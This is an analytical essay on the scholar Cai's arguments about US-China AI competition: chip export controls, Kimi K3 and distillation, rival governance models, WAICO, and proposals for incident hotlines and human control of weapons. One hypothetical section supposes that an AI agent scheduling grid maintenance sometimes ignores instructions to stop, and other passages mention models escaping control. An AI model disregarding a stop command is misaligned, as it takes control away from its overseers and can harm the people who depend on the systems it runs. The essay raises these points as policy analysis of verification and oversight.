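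Cai expects American pressure to raise China's costs at first and later to encourage it to find substitutes for American technology. Chinese developers now try to catch up with closed American models, which customers can use only through the company that owns them. In the long run, enough pressure might lead these developers to compete instead to supply the open models that the rest of the world builds on. She thinks Washington fears this outcome most.

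The experts in *Global Times* said restrictions would not halt China's progress. Cai is more careful, writing that a forcing effect is "possible, but it is not automatic", and that pressure could entrench the gap if China responds with duplicate projects and poor substitutes.

Cai's list of Chinese weaknesses starts with chips, including advanced manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory, packaging and software. Data in industry and healthcare follow inconsistent standards and do not move easily between institutions, and experts in chip architecture and basic research take years to train. Many Chinese applications work but are not yet reliable enough for medicine or finance. Customers abroad worry about data security and intellectual property.

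The shortage of chips also limits the open contest that Cai predicts. She says competition is moving from scarcity to diffusion, meaning how fast and how widely AI spreads. A model's weights cost almost nothing to copy, but running the model for millions of users still requires chips.

### Whether the chip controls have failed

Cai argues that Kimi K3 shows that years of restrictions "failed to prevent Chinese models from approaching the global frontier". She adds that, according to Moonshot's own technical report, the model trails the best closed American ones. Her description is accurate, but it is weaker as a judgment of the controls, because Moonshot did not have to rely on the hardware that the controls were meant to restrict it to.

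Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3, according to reporting by The Information cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Chinese laboratories could rent such chips in third countries without importing them. Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Separately, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, an Associated Press report. Whether the chips were rented or smuggled, Kimi K3 provides little evidence of what a Chinese laboratory could do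 without American chips.

The extent of distillation is also disputed. Anthropic reported more than 23 million suspected distillation exchanges by Moonshot and 3.4 million by another Chinese developer, Z.ai, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026). Moonshot has attributed Kimi K3's performance to its own changes to the model's design.

China remains far behind the United States in AI hardware. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Comparing two sites could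 mislead if China spreads its chips over more places, but production figures also show a large gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei is set to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, with export controls limiting its main ways of catching up.

American defenders of the controls can therefore accept Cai's point about Kimi K3 and still think the policy is working. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and argued that the more important American advantage was in total compute. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times the compute can run ten times as many copies of them for scientific research, cyber operations or weapons design.

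The compute needed to train leading models is also rising. GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors to train, and a leading model could need millions by 2030, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A laboratory that can get enough chips today may not be able to by then. Selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* from the Council on Foreign Relations.

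Cai's own points about opacity and dual use provide another argument for the controls. A government that cannot judge a rival's models has good reason to restrict chips, which it can at least count. But controls also encourage Chinese substitutes and add to Beijing's fears. Defenders of the controls have to show that the delay outweighs these effects, and a compute gap alone is not enough evidence.

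In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American chips. Data centres abroad that serve companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their users, and a licence is required to provide such companies with more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead.

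Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing access abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, is already late, partly because of better defences against distillation. The chip rule is too recent to have caused this delay, but it could prolong it.

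These reports fit the first two steps of Cai's sequence. Costs and delays come first, and Moonshot is now looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to evaluate Chinese processors. Z.ai has released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three or four times its size. If Moonshot's next model comes close to the best American models without large amounts of American hardware, Cai's claim that the controls failed will be much stronger.

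### The competition for third countries

The November rule also affects countries that the United States hopes to win over. It requires case-by-case licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for diverting chips to China. An American export programme is harder to promote to governments that must wait for permission to buy the chips.

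In *Triadic Contest*, Cai compares what the great powers offer developing countries. The United States promises secure technology and access to Western markets through schemes such as the Partnership for Global Infrastructure and Investment, but often presses its partners to avoid Chinese equipment. China's Digital Silk Road, the technological part of its Belt and Road programme, offers affordable 5G networks, data centres and technology transfer "without overt political strings attached". She acknowledges that recipients worry about debt and data security. The European Union offers help writing rules, which some governments find paternalistic or too slow for their economic needs.

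The contrast between American conditions and China's lack of them is too generous to China. A country that owes money for a network and depends on the supplier to maintain it is less free to offend that supplier, even if the contract has no political clause. Cai's mention of debt points to this, but she does not pursue it.

Many governments refuse to side with either the United States or China. Rwanda has brought in advanced Chinese infrastructure while passing its own data protection law. Indonesia has modelled its privacy law on the EU's and is writing its own guidelines for AI. Others accept Chinese investment while keeping security ties with the United States. Cai admires this bargaining but calls it fragile, because the great powers may retaliate and the core technology still comes from abroad.

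She advises Beijing to make such bargaining easier. She told Guancha that China should help other countries gain "greater choice in technology and stronger bargaining power", and become one option among several without replacing dependence on America with dependence on China. She suggests joint research and common standards with industrial countries such as Japan and France. For countries with strong demand for applications, she suggests locally adapted models, computing power and training.

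Other Chinese scholars have proposed a much more aggressive approach. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with government officials, published the essay *China's AI Strategy* in September 2025. It urges China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, including military systems. Di recommends a "land-grabbing" mentality, with China selling at a loss if necessary, and compares free open models to Mao Zedong's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. The aim is to gain data and revenue from the more than six billion people outside China and the United States.

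The two strategies may look alike to a buyer at first, since both begin with cheap, open Chinese models. The difference would appear later, when the buyer wanted to switch suppliers or keep its data at home. Open weights favour Cai's version, because a country that runs a model on its own servers does not have to send any data to China. Collecting data on the scale Di wants would require connected products and services, such as the cars, household robots and medical systems on his list.

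China is also short of hardware to offer other countries. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei shelved the global rollout of its AI chips in September 2026 because demand at home exceeded supply. For the next few years, a government that chooses a Chinese model will probably have to run it on American chips.

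## Rival models of AI governance and the case for limited cooperation

A country that buys AI from abroad also takes on rules others wrote, such as the supplier's terms of use or a foreign regulator's safety tests. Cai (2025), in *Global AI Governance*, describes a system in which the rules are fragmented, a few countries and companies hold most of the technology, and developing countries have little say. She asks only for enough common rules to prevent a disaster, and does not expect China, the United States and Europe to agree on how to govern AI.

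### Who writes the rules

The OECD, UNESCO and the G7 have each published ethical principles for AI. *Empowering AI governance* (Cai 2025) criticizes these initiatives because they differ in priorities and membership, nobody can enforce them, and declarations presented as universal tend to reflect Western liberal assumptions. By April 2026 Cai sounded more hopeful, telling Wu that international bodies had reached "a surprising degree of convergence" on safety, accountability, transparency and human oversight, and that problems begin when governments turn these principles into institutions. Her later view fits better with China's support for the Bletchley Declaration. It also implies that negotiators need common procedures more than new principles.

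Companies are often the first to set rules for AI. *Theoretical Responses to Algorithmic Power's Intervention in Global Governance* (Cai 2026) explains that the firms building AI systems write their own guidelines and testing tools, which spread through their suppliers and customers until they become industry custom. Cai's examples include the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in 2023, and Brazil, where she says lobbying by Amazon, Google and Microsoft delayed an AI bill in 2024. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization then turn the preferences of states and firms into shared terms and test methods.

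Cai calls these companies and bodies "quasi-governance actors", which slightly overstates the companies' role. In the Brazilian case, firms influenced a legislature but did not replace it, and Cai accepts that states can still control firms through legislation, procurement and compulsory audits. Cai and Zhang's *Exploring Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) uses principal–agent theory, which concerns how those who delegate a task can control those who perform it. The agent usually knows more than the principal, as an AI company does when a government relies on the company's own safety tests.

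Developing countries have the least control over any of this. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) trace their weakness to four inequalities: data centres and chips, capital and models, pressure to adapt to foreign regulation, and influence within international bodies. By their figures, Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6 percent of the American total. But these counts ignore the size of each centre, and they also put China behind Germany.

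Cai and Guan also object to treating the Global South as one actor. Most African Union members put development first, while ASEAN members try to balance outside rules. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to shape their own rules, and small island states mostly depend on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. Cai and Guan therefore doubt that these countries will soon form a third pole in AI governance. They expect looser cooperation on particular needs, such as affordable computing power and data in local languages.

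Cai and Guan care more about capability than about "seats at the table", because a government can sign a declaration without being able to test a model or judge a purchase contract. They propose international funding, shared testing tools and contract clauses that prevent a supplier from locking in its customers. Cai's work on digital sovereignty left open how a poor country can avoid an offer that rules out its alternatives, and these clauses are a partial answer. The country would still need lawyers and engineers who could tell whether a clause would work, and a supplier willing to sign it.

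### Three models

In *Triadic Contest*, Cai compares how the three largest powers govern AI and finds weaknesses in each.

| Model | How it works | Weaknesses Cai finds |
|---|---|---|
| American, "innovation-first" | Private competition, light regulation and public research money | A patchwork of rules and voluntary pledges; failures such as racial bias in healthcare algorithms |
| European, "rules-based" | Legal duties that increase with the risk of an application | Compliance costs, few large AI companies, and rules that may not suit other countries |
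| Chinese, "governance-led" | State coordination of investment, data and regulation | Self-reliance may limit access to foreign research; distinctive standards complicate cooperation; foreigners lack trust |

Europe's strength is its market of 450 million consumers. Foreign companies that sell there must follow its AI Act, and some then apply the same standards elsewhere, which scholars call the Brussels effect. But the EU has postponed some rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to China Observers' *China-US Algorithmic Cold War and Europe’s Strategic Dilemma*. The contrast between a strict Europe and a permissive America is therefore less sharp in practice than in Cai's comparison.

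She also judges the models by different standards. The American failures she lists include harm to patients and copyright infringement. The Chinese weaknesses all concern relations with the outside world, and she mentions no one in China harmed by the Chinese model. Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, was blunter about China's capabilities, writing that its AI sector lacked "breakthrough creativity" and that the country had long lagged in building international institutions, but she did not criticise how it governs.

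### China's initiatives and their critics

China has been trying to fill the institutional gap. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative asserts every country's equal right to develop and use AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. A year later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and published an action plan whose principles include respect for sovereignty, development and safety. Cai presents these efforts as a way to give developing countries a larger voice, and she told Guancha.cn that WAICO could also bring middle powers into discussions of rules and standards.

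Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, sees the same initiatives as an effort to spread state control over technology. Basu expects Beijing to use WAICO to settle positions with other governments before taking them to the United Nations. A Chinese language model might censor material on the right to protest wherever it runs. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* warns developing countries that the rules China wants to export will disregard human and political rights. An Indian critique, IDSA's *China’s AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, adds that exported technology carries ideological norms and biases. Basu acknowledges, however, that the United States shaped internet governance to suit its own values and companies.

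The warning about censorship can at least be tested, because anyone can question an open-weight model. Skilled users can also retrain the model to remove censorship, but countries with few engineers will probably run it as delivered, so the capability gap that Cai and Guan describe also affects how much foreign censorship a country imports.

In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. Two months later Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and other countries across Asia, Africa and Latin America became founding members of WAICO. No EU country joined. China Observers cautions that many members probably want technology and investment more than alignment with Beijing, and Indonesia has kept its large technology relationships with American companies. Membership is therefore weak evidence that a government supports Chinese norms or that Cai's claim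 about voice is right. Supporting Cai's claim would require a case in which smaller members changed or blocked a proposal that China wanted.

### The case for a managed contest

In Cai's account, rivalry leads each power to build its own chips, cloud services and models. These separate technologies lead to different rules, so companies duplicate work and regulators find it harder to rely on one another. As coordination weakens, dangers that cross borders become harder to manage, and the harm is greatest in developing countries, which are least able to cope with it.

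Her most serious example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. She argues that unless the major powers talk, they cannot agree on strict testing or on fail-safes for models that escape control. The race may reward "the most reckless" because each developer gains from moving quickly while everyone shares the risk.

The link between separate technologies and separate rules is doubtful. The EU relies heavily on American technology, as Cai notes, yet regulates it very differently from Washington. Countries with separate technologies can also reach agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated limits on nuclear arms. The opacity that Cai described in *Beyond the Thucydides Trap* is probably the harder obstacle to agreement on AI, because neither side can check what the other has.

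Cai concludes that the three models will not converge but can coexist under a "managed contest". The powers would keep competing for strategic advantage, within limits set by minimal coordination, partly compatible systems and shared rules on reducing risk. She gives three examples of tools for this. The first is an "algorithmic red phone", an emergency line between militaries that rely on AI, modelled on Cold War hotlines. The second is an international development fund, perhaps under the United Nations, to give poorer countries access to models and computing power. The third is a global registry where organisations would have to disclose high-risk AGI research.

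The emergency line is the easiest to imagine, since officials would only have to answer it and believe what they are told. The registry needs much more work, because Cai does not say which research it would cover, who would keep it, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not register.

In May 2026 Cai set out three principles for cooperation between Washington and Beijing:

- **Reciprocity** means that neither side writes the standards while the other submits to inspection.
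- **Boundaries** keep the talks on serious dangers, so that AI safety does not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.
- **Openness** gives the United Nations, other international bodies and developing countries a part in making the rules.

Under the first principle, she would accept compatible formats for evaluating models, a shared vocabulary of risk and exchanges on testing methods. She would not let one country's test results serve as an international standard, and she rejects "intrusive audits" of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters. Caution is reasonable because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so an inspection could be used to steal it. American companies would object to Chinese inspectors for the same reason.

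In August Cai drew up an agenda based on the principles. She proposed that the two countries set up emergency communication for major incidents, make their safety tests and incident categories roughly compatible, and help developing countries without demanding political alignment in return. She told Guancha.cn that they could also discuss a promise not to use AI to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear facilities.

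### A serious model failure

Suppose a Chinese company discovers that its AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, sometimes ignores an instruction to stop. Electricity companies in the United States and other countries use the agent to schedule maintenance. Under Cai's scheme, the two governments would already have agreed how to grade incidents, so Chinese officials would know that this one was serious enough to report and would notify Washington through a standing channel. If an American city lost power, Chinese officials could use the emergency line to explain that the cause was a malfunction and not an attack. American developers could then use the common test method to look for the same fault in their own agents.

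If Beijing then reported that the company had fixed the fault, Washington would want to know whether the repair worked, whether the company's unreleased models have the same fault, and how long the company had known. American engineers could test the repaired agent, more thoroughly if its weights were public. To answer the other questions, they would need internal records and access to unreleased models, and Cai's ban on intrusive audits would probably deny them both. Washington also could not tell whether a year without reports meant that no failures had occurred. Beijing would know even less if the fault were in a closed American model.

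Cai's August agenda includes "technical verification", but she does not explain how it would work. One method that might fit within her limits would be for each side's experts to put test questions to the other's models without access to the weights. They would learn how a model behaves but not why, and a developer could show them a different version from the one its customers use. Reporting flaws honestly is also risky, because a description of a flaw can teach a rival to exploit it. A government might reasonably wait to report a flaw until it had been fixed, but the warning would then be much less useful.

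### Human control of weapons

Cai told Guancha.cn that the most urgent task for cooperation is to stop AI from making military miscalculation worse. When Wu asked whether people can still control systems that shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, she answered that control moves to an earlier point. At the design stage, people set the system's objectives, training data and rules of engagement. At deployment, they decide where and under what conditions it may run. In operation, a person may have to approve every action, or may only supervise with the power to veto. Some systems, such as missile defences and drone swarms, may act faster than anyone can follow, in which case human control depends entirely on the earlier stages.

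This is a reasonable answer for a ship's missile defence, because the task is narrow and the captain can limit when the system is on. Drones searching a town for enemy vehicles are much harder to control in advance, because their designers cannot foresee every ambulance or tractor. Cai herself notes that learning systems keep adjusting to new data, sometimes with unforeseen results, so a system in the field may no longer behave as it did in testing.

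Opposing systems could also trigger each other. Cai gives the example of high-frequency trading programs, which can disturb world markets while acting autonomously. Each program may follow its rules, and the damage may come from how the programs react to one another. Automated weapons could escalate a clash in the same way, and no designer controls both sides. Human control at the design stage is therefore enough only where the task is narrow and commanders can strictly limit the place, time and targets. In other cases, a state that wants human control would have to slow the system down or not use it, and Cai does not say which she would choose.

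Putting a person in charge of each decision may not be enough either. Cai discusses Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army used in Gaza to help identify targets. People still had to check and approve the names, but in her view the system had narrowed their choices so much that they were often just confirming its results. She calls this substitution in fact, as distinct from substitution in law, where a machine would hold the formal authority.

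This distinction matters for her call to keep nuclear decisions under human control, a principle Presidents Biden and Xi had endorsed in November 2024. A leader with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack has the formal power to decide, but may have little basis for doubting the warning. An effective rule would have to cover early warning and intelligence analysis as well as the order to fire.

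Cai's evidence on the two armed forces is lopsided. *Triadic Contest* describes American military AI through specific programmes, such as the Pentagon's Replicator initiative to field large numbers of autonomous systems, and warns that automation could increase the risk of escalation. It describes China as modernising "under restraint", relying on official statements that China's defence policy is defensive and that it does not seek an arms race. It names no Chinese weapon or programme. A scholar in Shanghai may have little freedom to name them, but a foreign reader cannot use Cai's account to judge what China's forces can do. Cai writes that China faces growing expectations to make its AI governance more transparent, and her case for guardrails would be stronger if she applied those expectations to China's armed forces.

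### The talks of 2026

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At their summit in May 2026, the presidents discussed AI and agreed to hold further talks, which Cai took as a sign that official communication could survive the rivalry. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after another summit that month. Hotlines and human control of weapons were familiar ideas long before Cai wrote about them, so the overlap with her proposals doesn't show that either government was following her.

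Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke. The incident channel resembles the notification mechanism Cai wanted. As in her scheme, it remains unclear how either side would check the other's reports.

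US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Taken literally, the agreement is stricter than Cai's position, because she accepts that some defensive systems will act without a person. But if writing the rules of engagement in advance counts as involvement, the agreement would permit almost any weapon that she would.
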